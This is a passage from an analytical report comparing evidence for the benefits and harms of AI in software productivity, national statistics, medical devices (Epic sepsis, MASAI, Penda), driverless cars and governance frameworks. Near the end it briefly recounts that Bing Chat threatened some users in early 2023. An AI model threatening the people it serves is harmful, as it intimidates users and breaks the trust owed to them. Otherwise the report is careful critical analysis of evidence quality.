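| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a headline result of up to 180% more coding activity, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Those figures add together results for different groups of users. The autocomplete users adopted their tools in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so no single group of programmers increased its commits by 180%.

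The figures are also averages of each person's percentage change, and the least active programmers gained most. If one programmer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%.

Programmers may adopt a tool just as they start a big project, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a programmer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They went back a year because by 2025 many programmers who seemed not to use AI probably used it privately. They also ran the same analysis on two products that are not AI tools. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer, raised them by 23%. Even if all of the 23% came from programmers adopting tools in busy periods, most of the 109% increase for supervised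 agents would remain.

Demirer and colleagues think that people are holding back the output. Someone has to review the code, fit it together with everyone else's and decide whether it is ready to release, and AI has sped up these stages much less than typing. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage produces *g* times as much and the human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

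(0.75 × *g*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. They chose the two parameters behind this formula (0.75 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which gives the power of −3) to fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete users wrote 3.28 times as many lines, so the formula predicts a 55% rise in files changed, close to the actual 51%. An infinite amount of code would raise it by only 59%. After all five steps from lines to releases, infinite code would produce just 9% more releases. Supervised agents beat that limit, with 20%, probably because they also help with the later stages.

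The model assumes that the same formula applies at every stage, which is unlikely, and that nobody moves time from writing code to reviewing it, though any sensible team would. It is a useful illustration of a bottleneck, but not a forecast of how much software AI will eventually produce.

More software also doesn't mean more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that users aren't finding apps that suit them better. That seems too strong, because the number of apps with at least ten ratings may still have grown. At those shares, if new apps had doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, the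 number with at least ten ratings would have risen from 8,400 to 11,200.

Counting releases can also understate the benefit. A release can contain a small fix or a year of work, and the data cover only public projects. They leave out programs that companies write for their own staff and apps that people build for personal use, though many of those apps may be what METR calls Cadillac tasks.

University research centres helped to fund the study, but it is not fully independent of developers because some adoption dates came from Microsoft's confidential records of Copilot use. The researchers identified users of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from traces in public projects, which other researchers could check.

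### US productivity figures

National statistics cover everybody, including people no study would reach. The latest release of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. It was up 2.4% from the same quarter a year earlier and has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019.

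The quarterly figures fluctuate and are revised after publication. In November, the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6% growth for the third quarter of 2026. The estimate for the first quarter was revised from 0.8% to 0.3%, according to Quartz (2026). Earlier in the year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, which alone raised measured productivity for those years.

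These revisions are larger than the effect of almost any single product. If 5% of American workers used an AI assistant that saved each of them 3% of their hours, and they turned all of that time into extra output, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 0.15%, probably spread over several years. The growth estimate for the year to the third quarter of 2026 was revised from 2.1% to 2.4% in a single month. The national figures would therefore look much the same if the assistant were useless.

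The claimed effect of all AI together is large enough to matter in these statistics, but testing it requires an estimate of how fast productivity would have grown without AI, and the obvious estimates differ. Recent growth is 0.8 points a year above the 2007 to 2019 average of 1.5%, which would be consistent with Anthropic's estimate that AI could add 0.6 to 0.8 points a year, after its corrections for failed tasks and bottlenecks. But it is only 0.1 points above the average since 1947, which is 2.2%. The recent period also includes a pandemic, and almost three years of it came before ChatGPT.

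### How a gain shrinks between a task and the economy

In the Danish data, the time saved is much smaller when averaged over the whole economy than when measured on single tasks. Trials in similar occupations often find savings of 15% or more on the tasks tested. Danish users reported saving 3% of their working hours, mainly because many used chatbots only occasionally. About 60% of the people surveyed had used one for work, so the average saving for the whole group was about 1.8%. The 11 occupations surveyed account for about a fifth of the hours worked in Denmark, so their savings equal a little under 0.4% of all hours, about one-fortieth of the 15% found in trials. This estimate leaves out chatbot users in other occupations, but it also assumes the self-reports are accurate.

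Nothing has gone wrong with the technology at any point in that calculation. It is the same arithmetic as the task-share formula behind the growth forecasts, and the gain can shrink further for other reasons:

- **In the job**, some of the saved time goes to work that AI created. Among the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described, 35% consisted of checking AI output or making sure its use met ethical and legal rules.
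- **In the firm**, faster work piles up in front of the next person, as it does with code waiting for review. A firm may also have no use for more output. A call centre can't resolve more problems than its customers have, so a 15% gain in problems per hour lets it do the same work with 13% fewer staff hours. That is a real saving for the firm, but not for the people who lose their shifts.
- **In the economy**, one firm's gain may be another's loss. An advertising agency that uses AI to win a client from a rival has raised its own revenue without adding much to the total.

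The benefits may also be larger than these records show. People may use AI to move into better-paid occupations, as some Danish workers seem to have done, and firms may eventually redesign whole jobs around it. National output also leaves out most of the consumer surplus from free or cheap tools. Economists who study bottlenecks accept that the ceiling on gains can sometimes be high. Under a formula from the economist Charles Jones, cited by Demirer and colleagues, fully automating tasks that make up a share *s* of spending can raise output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). The limit is an 11% gain if those tasks make up a tenth of spending, and a doubling of output if they make up half.

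The right level at which to measure benefits depends on the decision. A firm choosing whether to buy a coding assistant should look at its own releases and costs. A developer that claims a model is good for society needs to estimate the benefit to society, since it counts the harms at that level. If it weighs a 15% gain on one task against a harm to the whole population, it overstates the benefit even if the 15% figure is accurate.

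### Whether the records are out of date

People who expect large gains from AI often reply that records lag behind the technology. This is a fair objection to the Danish study, a March 2026 paper whose pay data stop in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. But there was no sign of a pay gap starting to open towards the end of the period, even among people who had been using ChatGPT since 2023.

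The software records are much more current, and they respond to new models. The number of pull requests merged into public projects broke from its earlier trend in early 2025, when coding agents arrived. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By early 2026, Claude Code had signed more than 5% of all commits to public GitHub projects. If better tools were quickly producing software that many more people used, app store data should have shown some of that increase by spring 2026, but it did not. A delay could still be part of the explanation, because the study counts only an app's first three months and people may take longer to discover it. The data also don't cover the models released since then.

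A better argument for a delay is what economists call the productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a major technology, it first spends time on training, new procedures and failed experiments. The statistics count those hours but not the know-how they produce, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, when the firm uses the know-how. Humlum and Vestergaard think that Danish employers may be in this early phase. Electricity and computers are good precedents, since both took decades to raise measured productivity.

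A firm in the dip looks the same as a firm that has wasted its money, so the argument can be tested only if someone predicts which firms should recover and roughly when. The Danish data would suit such a test well. By the end of 2024, some workplaces had encouraged chatbot use, bought their own versions and trained their staff, while otherwise similar workplaces had done none of this. If the J-curve is the explanation, the first group should pull ahead in output per hour over the next few years, which researchers can check once they have the firms' accounts.

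## Medical AI and driverless cars

Hospitals and road-safety agencies were counting missed diagnoses and crashes long before companies sold AI for medicine or driving. Companies that sell sepsis alarms or driverless taxis claim benefits in the same units, so these benefits and harms are much easier to compare than hours saved and cyberattacks. Regulators already ask for evidence, though the amount varies widely.

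### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device can go on sale, and many kinds of medical software count as devices. The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) describes how its staff review high-risk devices and new kinds of device. The company supplies the data, and FDA staff consider what sort of benefit the device offers, how large it is, how likely a patient is to get it and how long it lasts. They ask much the same about harms, including those from false alarms and missed diagnoses. They also consider how uncertain the evidence is and whether patients have an alternative. They don't count theoretical benefits or risks.

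Few AI devices go through that process. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. About 97% had used a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. According to FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018), these applications don't typically include clinical data. This marginal comparison has the same weakness as a release rule that compares each AI model with the one before. A device can qualify by matching an older device that qualified in the same way, even if nobody tested whether the first device in the chain made patients healthier.

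Nearly half of the 691 public summaries gave no study design. Of the 368 that did, six (1.6%) described a randomised trial. Only 305 summaries made clear whether researchers had collected new data for the study or reused old records, and 49 of those used only new data. Three devices had results on patient outcomes.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent count, and its results are no more encouraging. It covers every AI device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. The team linked 34 of the devices to registered trials, and companies had sponsored 32 of those trials. Three of the trials measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The team found the trials through links in the FDA's own summaries, so it probably missed some that universities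 ran after a device was on sale.

Not every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. If software measures the volume of a heart chamber, it is reasonable to ask only whether the measurement is accurate. The gap between accuracy and patient benefit matters more for software that doctors use to identify which patients are ill.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records software, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

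In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores with their hospital's records and found an AUC of 0.63, a result that *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises. About 7% of the patients had sepsis. The model missed 67% of them and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. In a group of 100 patients, it would flag 18, of whom about two would have sepsis, and miss the other five patients with sepsis.

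*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside checks produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Some hospitals could therefore match Epic's figures, but a buyer couldn't know in advance whether its own hospital would. One likely cause of the gap was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it was credited with "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already started to treat.

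Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, this time in line with the developer's figure. The old model scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

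The 60% figure leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises ignoring scores that early. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases. Doctors may well have spotted many of these early cases, since people that ill on arrival are often hard to miss. The study measured how well the model predicts sepsis, and a hospital would still need to find out whether the alarms save lives.

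### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for any AI tool in medicine probably comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with nearly 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram's risk, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities paid for the trial.

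In a breast-screening trial, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

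The team had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just inside that limit. This is the right test for a tool that saves labour, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The groups had 82 and 93 cases, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, nevertheless presented the result as a 12% reduction, as Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial* shows. Lund University, which ran the trial, also presented it as a reduction, giving its *AI support in breast cancer screening* the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases". Independence from the manufacturer evidently doesn't prevent this kind of overstatement.

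The 29% also needs careful interpretation. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so the other 65 or so must be cancers that would have turned up at a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding a cancer a few years early can save a life, but treating one that would never have caused trouble only harms the patient. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is consistent with earlier detection but doesn't prove it. It would take years of further follow-up to learn whether fewer women die.

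### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has about four years of training, instead of a doctor. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Two studies, one conducted with OpenAI and one largely without it, tested almost the same tool in the same clinics within a few months of each other.

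In the earlier study, Penda randomly gave the tool to half its clinicians. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and write it up, and selected the 108 physicians who judged the errors. Those physicians did not know which visits had involved AI, which guards against bias. But they judged from the notes alone, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, and the calls reached only 39% of patients.

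The later study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, was a registered trial funded by the Gates Foundation and sponsored by PATH, a global health nonprofit. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

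Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the team estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, for example, 24 patients saw clinicians without AI and 329 saw clinicians with it. NPR, the US public radio network, reported "a 23% decrease" that was not statistically significant, in a story that Michigan Public ran as *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Readers could not tell from this that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

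The notes improved in this trial as well. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors was more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had used AI. But the trial found no improvement in several decisions that directly affect care, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotic. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

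The two studies agree closely. Both found better notes and no clear difference in how patients fared, but they put different results first. The OpenAI study's abstract estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda, and did not mention how patients felt afterwards. That figure implies about 400,000 visits a year. The later trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Over the same number of visits, that would be about 2,000 fewer failures a year, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. Preventing 2,000 failures would still be excellent value at four cents a patient, but that number is about a tenth of 22,000 and much less certain.

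### AI that writes doctors' notes

AI note-takers, or "ambient scribes", record a consultation and draft the medical note. In 2024 Microsoft surveyed 879 clinicians who used its product, DAX Copilot, and reported an average saving of five minutes per patient. The clinicians estimated these savings themselves, as did the civil servants who tried Microsoft's office assistant.

Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a randomised trial in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They assigned 238 doctors to DAX, to a rival called Nabla, or to neither, and used the records system's logs to measure the doctors' time on notes. Time per note fell by 9.5% with Nabla and 1.7% with DAX relative to the control group, and the DAX result was compatible with no saving.

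Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits, so the saving per use was probably larger. If all of Nabla's effect came from those visits, it would have cut the time spent on each note by roughly 30%. For a note that takes five minutes by hand, that is a minute and a half, whereas saving five minutes would mean the note took no time.

Time may be the wrong measure, though. Another 2025 trial, with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, found that a scribe made by Abridge reduced exhaustion. A hospital losing doctors to burnout might reasonably pay for that. Doctors in the Los Angeles trial also said the notes occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes, and a time log doesn't record the harm those mistakes could do.

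### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Analysts compare the taxis with human drivers by crashes per mile driven. Waymo's crashes are easy to count, but the human crash rate is harder to work out.

Analysts have to compare the same kinds of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that American police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Driverless fleets, however, have to report even minor bumps. Waymo's researchers therefore concentrate on crashes that cause an injury, set off an airbag or seriously hurt someone, and increase the human injury count to allow for unreported crashes.

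They also have to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If a county has 1,000 two-car crashes in a billion miles of driving, it has one crash but two crashed vehicles per million miles. A crash in Waymo's data usually involves only one Waymo car, so using the crash rate would halve the benchmark and make Waymo look worse than it is. The roads have to match as well. Waymo's benchmark uses ordinary cars on city streets in the counties where its taxis run, and leaves out motorways, which are safer per mile.

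Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, published the results in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles through January 2025, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes of all three kinds than the benchmark. At junctions they had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. By the end of June 2025, Waymo's website was reporting 96 million miles, with 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 80% fewer injury crashes of any kind.

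The journal's reviewers could assess the method, but peer reviewers don't normally audit a company's records. Outsiders can check quite a lot, because NHTSA has required operators to report crashes since 2021 and publishes the reports, and Waymo offers its crash list, mileage and benchmarks for download. The mileage comes from Waymo, but the company would have to overstate it fivefold to make an injury-crash rate equal to the human benchmark look 80% lower. Without any allowance for unreported human crashes, the reduction would be about 71% instead of 80%.

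In a 2024 paper written jointly with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with its own data on human drivers. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have been expected to have 78 and 26 over the same distance. Claims data avoid the problem of unreported crashes and also reflect who was at fault.

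Critics object that the average human driver is too weak a benchmark, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Swiss Re and Waymo addressed the objection about old cars by repeating the comparison with only recent models, and Waymo's injury claims were still 90% lower. A city deciding whether to allow the service should include drunk drivers in the benchmark, since they are on its roads, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver should expect a smaller benefit.

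Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions at these mileages. If human drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet has a chance of exp(−1.09 × *m*/100) of driving *m* million miles without a death. That chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, as Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016. A fleet that has had any deaths must drive further to provide equally strong evidence that it is safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars probably also kill fewer people than human drivers do, but this is inferred from the serious-injury results.

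Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anyone. In late 2025, school officials in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and Waymo issued a software recall that December. The company said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did, but accepted that they should have behaved better. A city that had only the crash rates would not have found the problem.

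### Tesla's figures

Tesla has for years published safety figures for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and compared this with a US average of one per 702,000 miles. By this comparison, Autopilot looks about nine times safer.

The two numbers measure different things. Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while the US average included all crashes reported to the police, many of which are too mild to set one off. Autopilot also requires a driver who is ready to take over, so Tesla's figure describes a person and a system working together. The cars were also newer than average.

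The largest problem is probably that people mostly use Autopilot on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. Suppose, as an invented example, that every driver has 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads. Someone who drives 90% of their miles on motorways would have 0.65 crashes per million miles, and someone who drives 30% there would have 1.55. The first would look 2.4 times safer, though both are equally good drivers.

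Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, made this kind of adjustment to earlier Tesla data. Teslas on Autopilot had crashed 43% less often than Teslas using only the company's other safety features. After he adjusted for motorway driving, the difference fell to about 10%, and after he also adjusted for drivers' ages, the crash rate on Autopilot was about 11% higher. Goodall had to take some of his figures from other studies of drivers, so his result doesn't prove that Autopilot is dangerous, but it does mean that the published numbers weren't enough to show it was safe.

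Tesla explained its definitions more fully in November 2025, when it released figures for its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but it did not publish the underlying records. It also asked NHTSA to withhold the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could count those crashes but not learn how they happened.

### What changes when someone else can check

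Michigan's researchers could test Epic's claim because their hospital had both the model's scores and the patients' records. The criticism came in 2021, and Epic's 2022 version addressed several of its points. Epic's next claim was accurate. But Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the old model in August 2025. A published check helps only the buyers who act on it, and many hospitals don't have a research team to run their own.

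Swiss Re loses money if it underestimates crashes, so it has a reason to get the figure right that neither Waymo nor an academic has. This incentive exists only where somebody has to pay for the harm, and no insurer receives a claim when a note-taking tool saves less time than its maker promised.

Regulators can compel disclosure. Waymo must report crashes under an NHTSA rule, so its crash counts don't depend on its goodwill. The FDA has comparable powers over devices, but it has recently chosen to require less information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, under guidance issued in January 2026, the FDA will generally not regulate some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA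 withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the next day. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* notes that the FDA also plans new frameworks for measuring how devices perform in real use, which could partly make up for these changes. In Kenya, the regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the trial happened because a foundation was willing to pay for it.

Cost is a weaker reason not to measure the benefits of medical AI than it seems. Bilal Mateen of PATH told NPR, in a story run by Michigan Public, that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures, some 14 times as many as took part. The organisers decided not to extend their trial. But during the earlier study, Penda recorded more than 500 eligible visits a day from patients who had agreed to the use of their data. At that rate, it would record 139,000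 visits in about nine months, or reach that many patients for follow-up in about two years if calls still reached only 39% of them. A clinic chain that randomly assigned the tool and improved its routine follow-up could learn whether the tool helped patients, without needing a research team to enrol them one by one.

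## Whether harms and benefits face the same standard of proof

Few AI systems have trial or crash records like those of breast-screening software and driverless taxis. Most come under general rules that require little evidence of benefit. In July 2026, Trisevgeni Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten sets of such rules, standards and tools for *Closing the AI Trust Gap* and found none that requires evidence of actual benefit.

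The ten include the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, a Swiss consumer label and Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox. The team rated each one strong, partial or none on several dimensions. Seven were strong on measurement. None was strong on impact, where eight were rated partial and two were rated none. A company could follow the NIST framework, meet ISO/IEC 42001 and pass the EU's assessment even if its product helped nobody.

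The ratings are the team's own judgements, and its proposed certificate would fill the gap it found. But anyone can check the finding against the published rules. Its main limit is that the ten leave out sector regulators such as the FDA, whose staff weigh benefits when they review high-risk devices.

Reports on individual models have the same gap. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders, for how fully they reported evaluations of seven kinds of social impact. All seven are harms or costs: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. For each kind, a score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little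 explanation, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result.

Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders 2.62. Some of that difference comes from the method, because a developer's report scored zero on every dimension it skipped, while the team found outside studies by searching for each dimension and so included only studies that had evaluated something. But the developers' scores are low even on their own, and some have fallen. Meta's reports on its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models each scored 3 on bias, and its report on Llama 4 scored 1. An interviewee from a for-profit developer told the team that companies often run these evaluations only when they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. A benefit study helps to sell the product, so developers have a reason to run one voluntarily, but less reason to make it demanding.

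### How state committees discussed benefits and risks

Policymakers give benefits more attention than risks. In *Regulating AI*, Nino Migineishvili and colleagues scored the reports of 18 US state committees on nine topics, including health, education and government services. For each topic, a report got 0 for benefits if it didn't mention any, 1 if it mentioned them in passing, and 2 if it gave them a whole section or developed them with a definition, several examples or recommendations. They scored risks the same way.

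A topic could get up to two points from each of the 18 reports, for a maximum of 36. The benefits of AI in government services got 30 points, or 83%, and the risks got 21, or 58%. In health, benefits got 23 points and risks got 17. In agriculture, no committee mentioned any risks.

The 83% measures how fully the reports discussed benefits, not how many committees discussed them or how well they supported their claims. The figure would be the same if fifteen committees scored 2 and three ignored the subject, or if twelve scored 2 and six scored 1. A committee that listed several ways a chatbot might help residents would get full marks even if nobody had tried one. The researchers complain that the reports treat what AI can do as interchangeable with the good it does.

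The scoring may also exaggerate the difference. The committees often described bias, misinformation or lack of transparency as general problems, without tying them to a sector, so a sector-by-sector comparison could miss those passages. Some omissions are still clear, since none of the 18 reports mentioned AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and 16% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. The committees also heard a lot from industry. Of New Jersey's 35 outside contributors, 19 came from companies and three from civic groups.

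Outside researchers and people who write general AI rules test for harms more often than for benefits, while policymakers accept benefits more readily than harms. Decision-makers usually ignore untested harms but often assume untested benefits will be as large as their supporters expect. In the formula from the opening section, B/H > d/k, testing more harms raises d and believing untested benefits raises k, so the two imbalances partly offset each other, though nobody knows whether they come close to cancelling out.

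### The materials paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool that suggested new materials to more than 1,000 scientists at an unnamed American company. The company had supposedly given the tool to some scientists before others, the same staggered design as the call-centre study. According to The Decoder (2025), the paper reported that teams with AI produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovations.

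The claims spread quickly, and Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists *The Economist* and the *Wall Street Journal* among those that cited the paper and notes that two leading MIT economists praised it. On 27 March 2025 the Congressional Research Service presented the 44% as a finding, without caveats, in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. Five days later European Central Bank president Lagarde (2025) cited the paper in a speech, *The transformative power of AI*, as evidence that the best performers gain most from AI.

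By then MIT had been looking into the paper for weeks. Daron Acemoglu, who made the sceptical growth forecast described earlier, and his colleague David Autor had helped the author and were mentioned in a footnote. They took their doubts to the university, which began a confidential review in early February. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), released on 16 May, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said the author was no longer at MIT. Privacy rules stopped it from publishing the review's findings, so outsiders can't tell whether any part of the experiment took place.

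The Congressional Research Service removed the study in a version dated the same day and added a note explaining why. In the March version, it had told Congress that the evidence conflicted, because AI helped the less experienced workers most in two studies and the most productive scientists most in the third. The two studies left in the briefing agree with each other. The published text of Lagarde's speech still cites the removed study.

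The paper would have done well on most of the earlier questions about independence. Academic grants paid for it, no AI company designed it, and it counted patents and materials instead of asking scientists how productive they felt. Its weak point was that only the author seems to have seen the data. Readers couldn't ask the company about it because they didn't know which one it was. Journals can miss this kind of problem too, but Congress and the European Central Bank used the paper before it had passed peer review.

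A false alarm about an AI harm could spread in the same way, and nobody has counted how often each kind of error happens. Official briefings could guard against both by relying only on results whose data a second party had seen. Under that rule, the materials paper would not have reached Congress, and much of what AI companies publish about their own products would not have qualified.

### Marginal risk and marginal benefit

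People who want strong evidence before governments regulate AI often propose a marginal-risk test, which counts a harm only if it exceeds what older tools already allow. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, quotes a version from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argued in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". A group of 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani also made research on marginal risk one of its four milestones for AI policy.

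Suppose researchers ask volunteers to write scam emails. With a search engine and an old template, the volunteers get 4 in 100 recipients to click, and with a chatbot they get 5. The test attributes only the one extra click in 100 to the chatbot, because the other four would have happened anyway. This comparison is sensible, because without it a critic could blame AI for everything a criminal can do with a search engine. A small difference can still matter at scale, since one extra click in 100 means 500,000 more people across 50 million emails.

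Casado's version also contains a burden of proof, in the word "once". Someone can agree that only the extra click counts and still think the company should show that the extra risk is small before it releases the chatbot. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell object mainly to this burden of proof. They point out that forecasts of marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative, so a government that waits to understand the risk may wait until the harm has happened.

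If the same test applied to benefits, it would count only what a system adds to older tools, and someone would have to measure that addition before anyone could use it to justify a release. Many of the figures in earlier sections would fail. Forrester's figure for the return on Microsoft's office assistant and the reported saving of 26 minutes a day for British civil servants have no control group, and Claude estimated the baseline for Anthropic's 80% time saving. The 14% gain in projects started in the Claude Code trial would pass, because the control group could buy rival tools. Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes and the cut in radiologists' reading in the Swedish breast-screening trial would also pass.

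Applying the same test to harms and benefits could also leave very little to weigh. If the baseline includes chatbots already on sale, the twentieth similar chatbot adds almost no harm and almost no benefit. A government could approve or reject each one on tiny differences without considering whether chatbots as a whole do more good than harm. Answering that would require estimates of total harms and total benefits, which almost nobody can produce.

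### The argument that people take benefits on trust

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* contains the fullest argument that demands for evidence favour the benefits of AI. It starts from the fact that companies choose what evidence to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet about dangers, but not about benefits such as time saved, because an engineer's email about a dangerous design can be used against them in court.

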